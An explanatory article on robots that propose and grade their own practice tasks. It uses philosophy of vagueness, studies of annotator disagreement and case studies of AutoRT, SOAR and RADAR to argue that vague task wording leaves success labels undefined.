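# Vague self-proposed robot tasks and undefined success

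## How a robot comes to set and grade its own tasks

In autonomous data collection, a robot records its own practice attempts as training data, with little or no human help. In the most recent form, an AI model also chooses the tasks. It uses a camera image to propose a task, the robot tries it, and a model then labels the result a success or failure. The system stores this label with the recording and later uses it to decide whether the next version of the robot learns to copy the attempt. Success is easy to check for some proposed tasks, but others, such as "tidy the counter", leave it undefined.

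### Why laboratories let robots practise alone

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other purposes, but no comparable stock of data exists for robots. A robot learns from recordings that pair camera images with the commands its motors were following at the same moment. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a proposal for a new robot-learning architecture, points out that someone has to run a robot or a simulator to produce these recordings.

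The usual way to collect robot training data is teleoperation, in which a trained person repeatedly steers a robot through a task by remote control, such as folding a towel, while a computer logs the position of every joint. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) compared the amount of data this produces with the amount used to train language models. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training material for a large vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The largest teleoperated dataset reported at the time came to about one year.

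The public supply of robot recordings is still small. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *HumanScale* that it totals roughly 20,000 hours, a little over two years. Each hour requires a robot, a steering rig, a prepared scene and an operator who is there throughout. Fifty people took twelve months to collect the 350 hours in DROID, a widely used dataset. *AIRoA MoMa* (2026), released in November, is much larger, with 5,025 hours from 44 robots at five sites, divided into 1.18 million successful attempts of about fifteen seconds each. Its makers believe it is the largest public set for robots that both drive and handle objects. Hardware has become cheaper, though it still needs an operator. The 3,500 hours in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) come from two-armed stations that cost $8,000, compared with $30,000 for the robot used for a slightly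 smaller collection.

Laboratories want more because more seems to work. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), a robot model's success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 17.1% to 44.1% as the training pool grew from 300 to 30,000 hours, and the curve was still climbing at the end. (The comparison did not hold computing power equal, so the data may not deserve all the credit.)

The available substitutes all have flaws. Simulators get friction and contact slightly wrong, and as Goldberg notes, an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Video of people at work is plentiful and surprisingly good. Ma and colleagues trained one version of a model on 5,000 hours of first-person human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, and the version trained on human video ended with 24% lower error in predicting a real robot's actions. But both versions needed further training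 on 1,500 real-robot demonstrations to fit what they had learned to a particular arm. Demonstrations by skilled people also leave out much of what a robot most needs to see. According to *Teach and Grow*, a set of successes is least likely to include near collisions, unstable grasps and the aftermath of earlier mistakes.

A robot practising by itself produces plenty of demonstrations. In *Tether*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the number of human demonstrations is limited by the hours people spend giving them. Their robot arm practised for 26 hours and recorded more than 1,000 successful attempts. People stepped in five times, for about one minute in total.

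### Once round the loop

The robot repeatedly describes the scene, proposes tasks, filters them, attempts one, judges the result, stores the recording with its verdict, and retrains. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *RADAR*, that does nearly all of this without a person.

The process begins with a photograph of the workspace. A vision-language model lists the objects it can find, with a rough shape for each, such as an oval lemon or a conical strawberry. The model, called the *proposer* in this role, then suggests a task that uses objects on the list, which rules out tasks with things that are not there. RADAR's proposer must also match each task to one of a few movements that people demonstrated in advance, such as matching folding a towel to the motion of closing a box. Other systems filter tasks more strictly. In AutoRT, which Google DeepMind's *Shaping the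 future of advanced robotics* (2024) introduced, a language model also rejects proposals that are unsafe or that the robot could not carry out.

The robot then attempts the task using a *policy*, the program or neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. An *episode* is one recorded attempt at one task, from start to stop.

The *judge* is the person, program or model that decides afterwards whether the task succeeded. In RADAR, it is a vision-language model. A language model first rewrites the command as a question about the finished scene, so "move the red object from the cloth to the table" becomes "Is the red object on the cloth or the table?" The vision-language model answers this question using a single photograph taken when the arm has finished. Because the answer may be wordy, another call to a language model reduces it to true or false, and this value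 is the *success label*.

A *success criterion* is a statement of what must be true for a task to count as done. RADAR does not define one separately. Any criterion the judge applies comes from the question, which a language model wrote from the proposal.

If the label is "false", the system immediately discards the recording and the proposer looks at the scene again. If it is "true", the system keeps the recording and tries to put everything back, following a plan the proposer made along with the task. This reset can also fail, and the two chances of success multiply. If the task and the reset each succeed 80% of the time, both succeed about 64% of the time. Wang and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to running such a system indefinitely. They leave the last step, retraining, to future work, and their experiments measure how often the arm succeeds but not how often the judge is right.

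*Tether* trains new policies only on the attempts that its judge labels as successes. The judge is a model that compares pictures from three cameras before and after each attempt. The new policies improved as the training set grew, until they could compete with policies trained on human demonstrations. Liang and colleagues also found the judge almost always right, although earlier work had found that such models too often labelled failures as successes. They suggest that the several camera angles and a model trained for robotics may explain the difference. The system also uses the labels to count successes for each task and favours the tasks with the fewest, so a wrong label would affect what the robot practises next as well as what it learns to copy.

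Some projects don't need labels. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model issue loose instructions such as "push the object forward" for up to eight hours at a time, including overnight. They used the recordings to train a model that predicts what the cameras will see next. Fumbled pushes are as useful as clean ones for this training, so nobody has to grade them. Labels are necessary when the robot is supposed to imitate its own successes.

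### When people fixed the test first

Robots were practising unattended well before language models could think up tasks for them. The best-known case is a grasping project at Google. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) set up seven robot arms, each over a bin of assorted objects, and gave them the single task of picking something up. An attempt succeeds if the robot is holding an object above a certain height at the end of the episode.

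A simple program graded each attempt. The arm moved out of the camera's view, and the camera photographed the bin. Then the arm made a dropping motion over the bin, and the camera took a second picture. The two pictures would match if the gripper had been empty, but a dropped object would change some pixels, so the program recorded a success when the difference passed a set threshold. Dropping the object also reset the scene for the next attempt.

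Because the task included the test and the reset, the arms could keep going. Over four months and about 800 robot-hours, they made 580,000 grasp attempts. Staff changed the objects every four hours during the working day and left the arms unattended at night and on weekends. At first a crude script controlled the grasping and succeeded 15 to 30% of the time. The learned policy took over once it reached 50%. After another 28,000 attempts with the improving policy, the robots picked up objects they had not handled before 96% of the time.

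The test made some mistakes. When Kalashnikov and colleagues checked 28 supposed failures of their best policy, they found 3 good grasps that the picture comparison had missed, probably because it can overlook small objects. The arm would also lift a toy octopus by a tentacle and end the episode, but the octopus would slip out on the way up, and the program would score a failure. The researchers remark that they could have required a greater height before an episode ended. These are ordinary measurement errors, and the researchers could find and count them because the criterion was separate from the test. People had written the criterion down before the first grasp, and it stayed the same for all 580,000.

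Household tasks seldom have such a convenient test. *Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues, contrasts grasping with washing a cup, which has no simple check and no automatic reset. Even perfect washing movements do not show that the cup is clean; cleanliness, they write, "needs its own observable criterion". One option is to train a model to judge success. In RoboCat, a later system that the survey describes, vision models learned to recognise success from labels supplied by crowd workers, though people still started and stopped data collection.

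*Tether* also relies on people to define the tasks. A model chooses what to try next from a list that the researchers wrote, with entries like "place pineapple on shelf". They designed the list so that the end of one task is a possible start for another. The researchers had therefore thought about each task before the robot attempted it, and could have noticed if there was no way to tell whether the robot had succeeded.

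In open-ended proposal, nobody agrees beforehand on what a task's wording requires. The proposer makes up a task from whatever is in the photograph, perhaps one that no one has set before, and the judge first sees it after the attempt is over. The judge, which may be a different model from the proposer, then has to decide what the wording means.

Another October 2026 survey, *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues), shows that models now commonly judge robots' attempts, but the resulting data collections are still small. In FIND, a vision-language model grades each attempt from the instruction and a pair of before-and-after images; the system gathered 456 episodes in six hours. The largest real-robot collection in the survey's comparison, at about 30,500 recordings, comes from SOAR, in which a model also identifies the tasks. None of these collections comes near the size of the 2018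 grasping project's. General-purpose models can now also collect the data themselves. In work covered by the survey, Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produce 20 successful demonstrations on a real robot for each of four tasks, then added 20 human demonstrations per task. The resulting policies completed 41 of 80 test trials, the same number as policies trained on 40 human demonstrations per task. Nobody tested policies trained on the 20 human demonstrations alone, so it is unknown how much the model's demonstrations contributed.

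In Zero2Skill, another system in the survey, people can correct the success criteria after the robot has collected its data, and the system then relabels the old recordings. An episode can therefore change from failure to success, or the reverse, even though its recording is unchanged.

### A mug and a counter

Tidying is a natural thing to ask of a robot. Google DeepMind opened its account of AutoRT with a person telling a household helper to "tidy the house", and an instruction to tidy up the objects on a table accounts for 842 hours of the training data behind *AIRoA MoMa*. Suppose a proposer generates two tasks for a kitchen, "put the red mug in the sink" and "tidy the counter". The policy attempts both. For each attempt, the judge receives the last camera frame and the task rephrased as a question, as RADAR's judge would.

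For the mug task, the judge has to find a red mug and the sink in the picture, then decide whether the mug is in the sink. It can get this wrong if the tap hides the mug, the gripper is still holding the mug over the basin, or there is a second red mug on the draining board. But these are questions about where things are, and a person could check the answer by looking at the sink itself.

For the counter, suppose the last frame shows a kettle, a loaf in its bag, three letters in a stack, a damp cloth and some crumbs by the toaster. To answer "Is the counter tidy?", the judge first has to decide what counts as tidy. The letters and crumbs may or may not count as mess. Stacking the letters may be all the robot accomplished, but the last frame does not show how they lay before. If the robot had pushed everything into the sink, the judge would have to decide whether a bare counter counts as tidy.

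## Why an undefined goal makes the success label arbitrary

The task's wording is unclear, so a sharper camera would not help the judge with the counter. Wording can be unclear in four ways. People often call all four "ambiguous", but a judge would need to know something different in each case.

### Four gaps in the wording

Strictly speaking, a sentence is *ambiguous* if it has several distinct readings. "Put the spoon in the mug on the tray" could mean that the robot should move the spoon that is already in the mug onto the tray, or that it should put the spoon into the mug that is on the tray. Both readings are clear, so a judge who knew which one the proposer meant could easily grade the attempt.

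A word is *vague* if it has borderline cases and no sharp cut-off. "Stack the letters neatly" has a single reading, but a stack with one envelope sticking out by a centimetre is neither clearly neat nor clearly not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, a speaker can settle an ambiguous word by saying which sense he meant, but he can't settle a vague word that way. If he declares that "neat" means "no edge more than five millimetres out of line", he has made a new rule, perhaps a good one, that was never part of the word's meaning.

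In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, the philosopher Kit Fine (1975) used made-up number words to distinguish vagueness from ambiguity and generality. Suppose we are told only that numbers above 15 are "nice" and numbers below 13 are not. The word is vague because its meaning is incomplete, so we can't tell whether 14 is nice. If the word instead has two full definitions, one with the cut-off at 15 and one at 14, it has too much meaning and is ambiguous. A word that simply means "above 15" is general, since it covers many numbers, but it is neither vague nor ambiguous.

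Generality does no harm until somebody fills in a missing detail, and then it becomes *underspecification*. Taken literally, "Put the mug away" has one broad meaning, which putting the mug in the cupboard, on the shelf or in the dishwasher would satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ambiguity* (2011) uses the sentence "I ordered filet mignon", which leaves open whether the meat should arrive cooked. Raw meat would be wrong for a diner but fine for a butcher's customer. Similarly, a proposer looking at an open cupboard may mean "in the cupboard", while a judge who sees the mug on a shelf may count that as success.

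Roboticists often use "ambiguity" for missing details of this kind. *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (2025), by Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues, describes a model that looks for instructions that could refer to several similar objects and asks the user which one they mean. In trials on a real robot, this raised average success from 69.6% to 97.1%, so missing details can cause many failures, and a short answer can supply them. But a robot practising overnight has nobody to ask, and the model was also bad at identifying ambiguous instructions. Only 48% of those it flagged in real-world images were ambiguous. The dataset was balanced between ambiguous and unambiguous instructions, so flagging every instruction would have done about as well.

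The last gap is that the instruction may not say *when to check* for success. A robot told to stand a broom in the corner may leave it upright, but the broom may slide to the floor ten seconds later. Whether the robot succeeded depends on when the judge looks. Wang, Ung and colleagues (2026) warn in *RoboPlayground*, which describes a system that turns sentences into simulated robot tasks, that tasks with identical descriptions can produce different results for this reason, or because they allow different tolerances. Their software therefore places the objects in the goal position, lets them settle, and accepts the task only if the goal still holds some time later. Other instructions concern the whole episode, such as carrying a bowl of soup to a table without spilling any. A photograph of the bowl on the table can't show whether the robot spilled soup on the way there.

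"Tidy the counter" has most of these problems at once. "Tidy" is vague, nothing in the sentence tells the robot where to put things, and nobody has decided whether the letters must stay stacked after the next draught. (Even "counter" is ambiguous, since it can mean a plastic disc in a board game, but the photograph takes care of that.)

### One sentence, several tests

A *success predicate* is a function that takes a state of the world and returns true if the task has succeeded and false otherwise. Wang, Ung and colleagues write it as G: S → {0, 1}, where S is the set of possible states and 1 means success. A vague task description fits several such functions.

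A(u) is the set of success predicates that a competent speaker could accept as readings of the sentence u. For the spoon example, A(u) has two members. For "neatly", it has one for every threshold someone might reasonably choose. A missing detail adds one predicate for each way of filling it in, and an unstated time adds one for each moment the judge might look.

The proposer means one member of the set, G_P, and the judge applies one, G_J. The policy's attempts end in various states s, some more often than others, and D is the distribution of those final states. Disagreement is then the probability that the two predicates differ on a final state:

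d = Pr(G_P(s) ≠ G_J(s)), with s drawn from D.

If A(u) has only one member, d is zero. Otherwise, d depends on the policy as well as the sentence. A policy that only waves its arm ends in states that are failures under every reading, so the proposer and judge agree. They start to disagree when the policy is good enough to get the task partly right. Checking a judge on early, failed attempts can therefore make a vague task look well defined.

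Fine proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every way, and neither otherwise. A robot's final states fall into three similar groups: those that succeed on every reading of the task, those that fail on every reading, and those that succeed on some readings and fail on others.

### Wrong labels and undefined labels

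Suppose the mug is in the sink, but a reflection on the tap leads the judge to answer "no". That label is wrong, because the attempt succeeded under every reading of the task. If the robot has stacked the letters and left the crumbs, no observation of the kitchen can settle whether the counter is tidy. The correct label for that episode is undefined, but the system will still store a yes or a no.

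Philosophers make a similar distinction between relative and absolute borderline cases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, people cannot tell by looking at a boy whether he is obese, so his mother calculates his body mass index. This is a relative borderline case because a better method may settle it. In an absolute borderline case, no method would settle the question because the question is incomplete. To tell which kind a disputed episode is, one can ask whether another photograph or a person on the spot could help settle it.

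Epistemicists deny that absolute borderline cases exist. They hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, so one particular crumb would make a tidy counter untidy. Even if they are right, this would not help the judge, who could never identify that crumb. The encyclopedia entry also warns that people can give up on a question too early. For example, one can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage down, even though the question sounds like a riddle. There might also be a decent test for whether a pan is clean.

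The same distinction arises in data labelling. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) separates mistakes, such as lapses of attention, from variation in which more than one answer is plausible. Labellers mostly agree on whether an image contains a bird, but much less on whether a comment is toxic, and Plank argues that a single "correct" label often makes no sense for questions like toxicity. Similarly, whether the robot succeeded has more than one plausible answer in the counter task, but not in the mug task.

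One way to tell mistakes from legitimate variation is to ask people to review their own answers later. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, judged whether one sentence followed from the other, and gave a reason for each label. They later reviewed the labels and reasons, including their own. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it now rejected it, but if that annotator stood by it, it could be legitimate variation even if the others had outvoted it.

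Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used these data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* to test a model that splits a label into a truth that everyone shares, each annotator's own stable reading, the difficulty of the item, the annotator's general habits, and momentary slips. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, partly because the researchers identified those items from the pattern of labels. When annotators reviewed their own labels, they were somewhat less likely to take back a label on an ambiguous item than on a clear one (odds ratio 0.68). Apparently many of the departures from consensus were readings that people were prepared to defend.

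A yes-or-no label cannot record "it depends". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) models how this affects the recorded labels. Let θ* be the distribution of answers that raters would endorse after careful thought, where a rater may endorse both yes and no. The observed distribution is O = F(Eθ*), where E adds the effect of slips and F describes how people choose when they have to pick one option. Two judges who share the view that "you could call it either way" can therefore record different labels because they break the tie differently. In the paper's study of toxicity ratings, the usual way of choosing a judge picked a model that performed 34% worse than the one chosen when this was taken into account.

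### A hundred attempts at one counter

In an invented example, a robot makes 100 attempts at "tidy the counter", and three judges who see each result accurately interpret the task in three different ways. In the ten attempts that clear the counter completely, the mugs also end up in the sink.

| How the attempt ended | Attempts | "Mugs in the sink" | "Everything cleared" | "Open working space" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
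| Mugs in the sink, the rest left alone | 40 | success | failure | failure |
| Everything cleared and wiped | 10 | success | success | success |
| Everything in a heap at the back | 20 | failure | failure | success |
| Nothing achieved | 30 | failure | failure | failure |
| **Total successes** | | **50** | **10** | **30** |

The same recordings give a success rate of 50%, 10% or 30%, and nobody has misperceived anything.

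Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. "Mugs in the sink" and "open working space" give the same label to the 10 full clearings and the 30 attempts that achieved nothing, so the observed agreement is 40/100 = 0.40. To find the chance level, take how often each judge says yes, which is 0.5 and 0.3. Two judges who answered at random at those rates would both say yes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of the time and both say no 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of the time, which makes 0.50 altogether. Then

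kappa = (0.40 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = −0.2.

The judges using "mugs in the sink" and "open working space" agree less often than if they had ignored the recordings and answered at random. The other pairs agree more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.2 for "mugs in the sink" and "everything cleared", and about 0.41 for "everything cleared" and "open working space".

All three readings agree on 40 of the 100 attempts, counting 10 as successes and 30 as failures. They disagree on the other 60, so those labels are undefined in Fine's sense. The boundary of this disputed group is itself vague, because there is no official list of readings. Someone could change the total by adding "everything squared up against the wall" as a reading, or by insisting that a heap at the back is not tidy by any standard.

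Some comparisons hold even when the goal is undefined. Fine pointed out that logical relations can hold between borderline statements. For example, a blob on the border between pink and red may be hard to classify, but it is not both. Similarly, a cleared and wiped counter does at least as well as one where only the mugs have moved on all three readings here. But other rankings depend on the reading. The mugs-only result ranks above the heap under "mugs in the sink", and the order is reversed under "open working space".

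### Steady judges and wavering judges

The labels' effect on training depends on whether the judge keeps to one reading. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* entry illustrates the two possibilities with the word "tall". A person might always use the same height threshold, or the threshold might vary from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. In the second case, a man of 180 cm counts as tall half the time, a man of 185 cm about 84% of the time, and a man of 170 cm hardly ever, so the variation only matters near the border.

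Suppose the proposer meant "everything cleared", but the judge always applies "mugs in the sink". The system keeps 50 recordings as successes, and 40 of them fail the proposer's standard. Because the labels are consistent, a policy trained on these recordings can become very good at moving mugs while the task is still labeled "tidying". If the same judge then grades the new policy, the policy will score highly.

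Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated this contrast for language data. They created 3,000 examples with known correct labels, corrupted the labels, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the examples, and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels. They did this for 200 levels of corruption. When the errors were random, the network largely did not learn them, and it scored higher on the correct labels than on the corrupted ones. When the simulated labeller overused one category, the network learned to overuse it too, and it scored higher on the corrupted labels than on the correct ones. Where the real pattern was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8, which many researchers treat as a guarantee of quality.

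A wavering judge's errors are not evenly spread, though such a judge sounds preferable. Suppose it picks one of the three readings at random for each of the 100 attempts. It will keep all 10 full clearings, about 13 of the mugs-only attempts, about 7 of the heaps, and none of the attempts that achieved nothing. A third of the training set then shows the whole job and the rest shows two different ways of doing part of it, so the policy is trained on a blend. Still, a full clearing is three times as likely to be kept as a partial one, so the labels favour the result that satisfies all three readings.

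If such a judge labeled the same 100 recordings again, it would repeat its earlier label on about 73 of them. People can be just as inconsistent. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 crowdworkers labeled 50 items from each of four language tasks, then labeled them again two weeks later. The workers matched their own earlier answers 74.2% of the time and each other's 66.7% of the time. The study used items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so these figures describe difficult cases. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) likewise distinguishes a rater's changing answers on borderline comments from misclicks and carelessness.

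A project can find out whether its judge gives inconsistent answers by running it twice on the same input, but finding out why is harder. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that when people disagreed with each other but not with themselves, this would point to differing perspectives, and that when they also disagreed with themselves, it would point to ambiguity or difficulty. But when two experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their categories did not match the agreement figures, and the experts hardly agreed with each other.

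### When one model both proposes and judges

If the same model proposes and judges the task, one might expect "tidy" to have the same meaning at both steps. G_P and G_J would then be the same function, and d would be zero.

Researchers have tested this idea on text. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) includes a task in which a model rewrites a sentence to make it more humorous and then has to answer whether the rewrite is more humorous. In the simplest version, the model counts as consistent if it says yes. (A model that said yes to everything would pass, and the paper goes on to refine the definition.)

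*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports 3,951 tests of this sort on ten models and 491 concepts. A model had to produce something with a given property, such as an example of a concept, and then judge whether it had the property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the averages for six tests involving examples and attributes ranged from 0.60 to 0.91, but Mistral Large scored −0.44 when it had to produce something that was *not* an example of a concept and then check it. Gemini 2.5 listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch, such as being clearly marked and strategically important, and then denied that the line had all of them. When the researchers reran 200 tests five times each, the most common result came up 92% of the time, so random variation cannot explain all of the inconsistency. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.2,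 and later models may well be more consistent.

A robot's judge also has a harder task than these models did, because it doesn't grade the proposer's own work. The proposer writes a sentence, and a policy then leaves the counter in a state that the proposer may not have accounted for. *RankAlign* (2025) criticises earlier consistency tests for covering only answers the model had generated, and argues that generator and judge should agree across the whole range of candidate answers. A proposer and judge could agree about a wiped counter but disagree about one with objects piled at the back.

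The proposer can write "tidy the counter" without having settled whether a tidy counter can have crumbs on it, so there may be no interpretation for the judge to share. The judge has only that wording and a photograph the proposer never saw. If the model rates both "success" and "failure" as reasonable answers, using the same model as proposer and judge doesn't determine which one it will record.

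Even perfect agreement would solve only part of the problem. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared their consistency scores with a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more also tended to repeat more of the mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for medical knowledge. The evidence is observational, and the link appears only between models, of which there were ten. Still, a model could plausibly be consistent by approving its own errors. The person who eventually tells the robot to tidy the counter may also interpret the task differently from the model.

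Using one model for both roles probably does lower d, and it costs nothing. It cannot show that d is low.

### Whether averaging helps

Running thousands of episodes reduces the random error in a measured success rate, but it doesn't remove the difference between two definitions of success. With a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points after 100 attempts and half a point after 10,000. With either number of attempts, the true rate would still be 50% if success means "mugs in the sink" and 30% if it means "open working space."

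Those two success rates differ by only 20 points, but the labels differ on 60 of the 100 attempts. One reading counts 40 attempts as successes that the other counts as failures, and the reverse is true of another 20, so the differences partly cancel in the averages. Two readings could even give the same success rate without agreeing on a single success. This matters a good deal when each label decides whether a policy will imitate the recording, though it might not matter to someone who only wants the overall rate.

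If the judge's standard for success varies between episodes, collecting more episodes makes the mix of outcomes in the recordings kept more predictable. In the invented example, about 44% of those recordings would show only the mugs moving, 33% a full clearing and 22% a heap, however many attempts the robot made.

One could instead ask several judges about each episode and keep only the unanimous verdicts. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) models hard cases as ones where each annotator in effect flips a coin. Two judges flipping fair coins have a 1/2 chance of agreeing, whether on yes or on no, and five have a 1/16 chance.

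Two judges would agree by luck on 30 of the 60 disputed attempts. Together with the 40 clear cases, that makes 70 agreed labels, of which 43% would be arbitrary. Five judges would agree by luck on only about 4, so under a tenth of the agreed labels would be arbitrary, but more than half the recordings would have to be discarded. Adding judges helps only if they waver independently. Five copies of a model that always reads "tidy" as "mugs in the sink" would agree every time.

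A majority vote has a related weakness, because its result depends on who is on the panel. If each of the three readings in the table gets one vote, only the 10 full clearings pass, so the result is the same as under "everything cleared". If a second supporter of "mugs in the sink" replaces the judge who holds that reading, 50 attempts pass. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) found the same dependence with real raters. Two human panels had rated the same items, and both panels' average ratings were reliable (0.79 and 0.83). An automatic judge looked strongly validated when measured against one panel, but uncorrelated with human opinion when measured against the other.

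## What robots in the field proposed, and how success was recorded

The tidy counter is an invented example, but AutoRT's language model proposed tasks much like it. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) includes the system's prompts and a sample of its proposals. Over seven months, 53 robots in four office buildings made about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,650 different instructions. Each robot had an arm, a mobile base and a head-mounted camera, and one person usually supervised three to five robots.

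### How the prompt shaped the task

Before each attempt, AutoRT randomly chose one of three ways to control the arm, then prompted the language model for tasks suited to that method. The language model's only information about the scene was text that a vision-language model had produced from the robot's camera image.

When a short program controlled the arm, the prompt allowed only "pick" followed by an object, as in "pick orange". When RT-2, a Google model that turns images and instructions into movements, controlled the arm, the prompt offered seven sentence patterns, including "open x", "place x upright" and "move x near y".

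The prompt was much freer when a person was going to steer the robot. Human time was scarce and the researchers wanted varied movements from it, so they told the model that "None of the tasks should be boring pick and place". They asked for "complex, creative, precise and dexterous motions" that would still be useful, and gave inserting a key into a lock as an example. That example shows that a creative task can have a clear end, since the key is either in the lock or not, but the researchers didn't ask for one in the prompt.

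The task wording got vaguer as the controller got more capable. "Pick orange" is fairly specific, although someone still has to decide how high the robot must lift the orange. "Move orange near paper" doesn't specify the distance. A task for a human operator could leave almost any detail unspecified.

### Cords, plants and "a different location"

Ahn and colleagues tested several versions of the proposer by putting a robot in front of five scenes and collecting 75 proposals from each version. One scene had a toy, some electronics and a loose cord on a table. A version without human guidance proposed "I can arrange the cord and cable on the table neatly". "Neatly" is vague in the strict sense, since a coiled cord would probably satisfy everyone but a cord pushed straight against the wall might not.

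The same version proposed picking up the toy and placing it "in a different location". This has the opposite problem of being too general, because moving the toy by a centimetre would literally satisfy it. A judge who expects the toy to end up somewhere sensible would fail most of the attempts a literal judge would pass. The judge also needs to know where the toy started, so a photograph of the finished scene isn't enough.

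In another scene, the researchers asked for gardening tasks, and the proposer suggested that the robot rearrange the plants "for better aesthetic appeal". Two people could look at the same before-and-after pictures and disagree about whether this had worked, and no further evidence would settle the disagreement. The proposer also suggested moving a potted plant so that it would get more sunlight. A light meter could settle many disputes about that result, but a single photograph taken on a cloudy afternoon could not.

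Some proposed tasks have a clear goal but end in much the same state as they began. For "Pick up the glass from the table and put it back down", the last frame would look right even if the robot had never moved. Other proposals, such as "Put the pear into the cup", are completely definite.

Human guidance sometimes supplied the missing detail. When the researchers asked "How would you clean this mess?", the model proposed putting the toy in a nearby storage bin and a glass in the dishwasher. Without guidance, it had suggested only a different location. Knowing the purpose may have helped the model choose a destination. But the same guidance also produced a vague proposal to organise the electronics for "a cleaner work space", and the few printed examples can't show whether guidance more often led to specific proposals or vague ones.

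Ahn and colleagues collected these proposals before the filtering step and printed only a selection. The proposals are good evidence of the kind of task a language model proposes for robots, but they don't show how often it proposes vague ones, or that any robot tried to make the plants prettier.

### What the filter looked for

AutoRT used another language-model prompt to either assign each proposal to one of the three controllers or reject it with a reason. The rules forbade harming people, handling sharp or electrical things, lifting anything heavier than a book, and doing tasks that need two arms. The prompt also included 14 worked examples, five of them rejections. For instance, a new jug for the water cooler is too heavy, and the robot can't pick up a shadow because "a shadow is not a real object".

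None of the five rejections was for an unclear goal. One accepted example even makes a task less definite by changing "Pour the kettle you are holding into the plant" to "water the plants", which no longer specifies the kettle or the number of plants.

The researchers also tested the filter on a scene with scissors and a fire extinguisher, using a proposer prompted to suggest unsafe tasks. One proposal was to arrange both objects "neatly on the table". The full filter rejected it because the scissors are sharp and the extinguisher is heavy. A simpler version without the safety rules accepted it word for word. Neither version was prompted to check whether anyone could tell when the task was done, and neither objected to "neatly".

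For teleoperated tasks, the human operator was a last check and could refuse a bad proposal. An operator who accepted a vague one would have had to choose an interpretation and carry it out.

### Success rates without a stated test

Ahn and colleagues report how often each controller succeeded:

| Controller | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking program | 73,293 | 21% |
| Human teleoperator | 3,060 | 82% |
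| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

They do not explain who or what decided that an attempt had succeeded. After each attempt, the system scored how unusual the recording looked compared with earlier data, and the robot moved on. The code for the picking program closes the gripper, raises it towards a point 25 centimetres higher and stops, without checking whether the gripper is holding anything.

This makes the 82% hard to interpret. The operators were surely better than the picking program, but they were also doing different tasks and had some freedom to interpret them. If the operator also supplied the label, the same person decided what "neatly" meant and then confirmed that the result matched.

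Vague wording probably did little damage to the dataset as a whole. The scripted program, which was supposed to attempt only plain picks, accounted for 95% of the attempts and, by the reported rates, about 15,400 of the roughly 17,900 successes. The free prompt produced at most 4% of the attempts, so AutoRT is mainly an example of a model inventing vague tasks, and less of a robot training on them.

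The labels may still have affected training. The researchers fine-tuned RT-1, an older Google policy, on AutoRT's data using what they call filtered imitation, but they don't describe the filter. On wiping tasks, the policy went from one success in ten trials to three. One test instruction was "wipe table", and the write-up gives no standard for a wiped table.

### A fixed list for each scene

A Berkeley group designed SOAR to run without people. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) points out that AutoRT had no automatic way to detect success, which suggests that its labels came from people. In SOAR, five small robot arms worked on tabletops for about 120 robot-hours across ten scenes. Plexiglass barriers kept objects from falling off overnight.

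The researchers wrote a list of two to six tasks for each scene, 36 in all, instead of letting a vision-language model propose tasks freely. The model they used, CogVLM, was poor at judging what the arms could do and might suggest opening a microwave that was out of reach. Most of the listed tasks come in pairs that undo each other, such as putting a mushroom in a bowl and taking it out again. CogVLM identifies which tasks on the list remain to be done, and the system then chooses the one it has tried least.

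To find which tasks are still available, SOAR turns each one into a yes-or-no question and records which answer means the task can still be done. For "put the green block into the brown bowl", the language model GPT-4 writes "Is the green block in the brown bowl?" and records "no" as that answer. CogVLM then answers the question from a photograph, and GPT-4 reduces its reply to true or false. After the attempt, SOAR checks for success in the same way, using the last frame. It can often reuse the original question, with the opposite answer now counting as success.

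The system therefore has a form of the success criterion before the robot moves. If it reuses the question to judge the result, the proposer and the judge can't apply different standards to the block, because the task was already defined as changing the answer from "no" to "yes". In RADAR, by contrast, the language model writes the question only at the evaluation stage.

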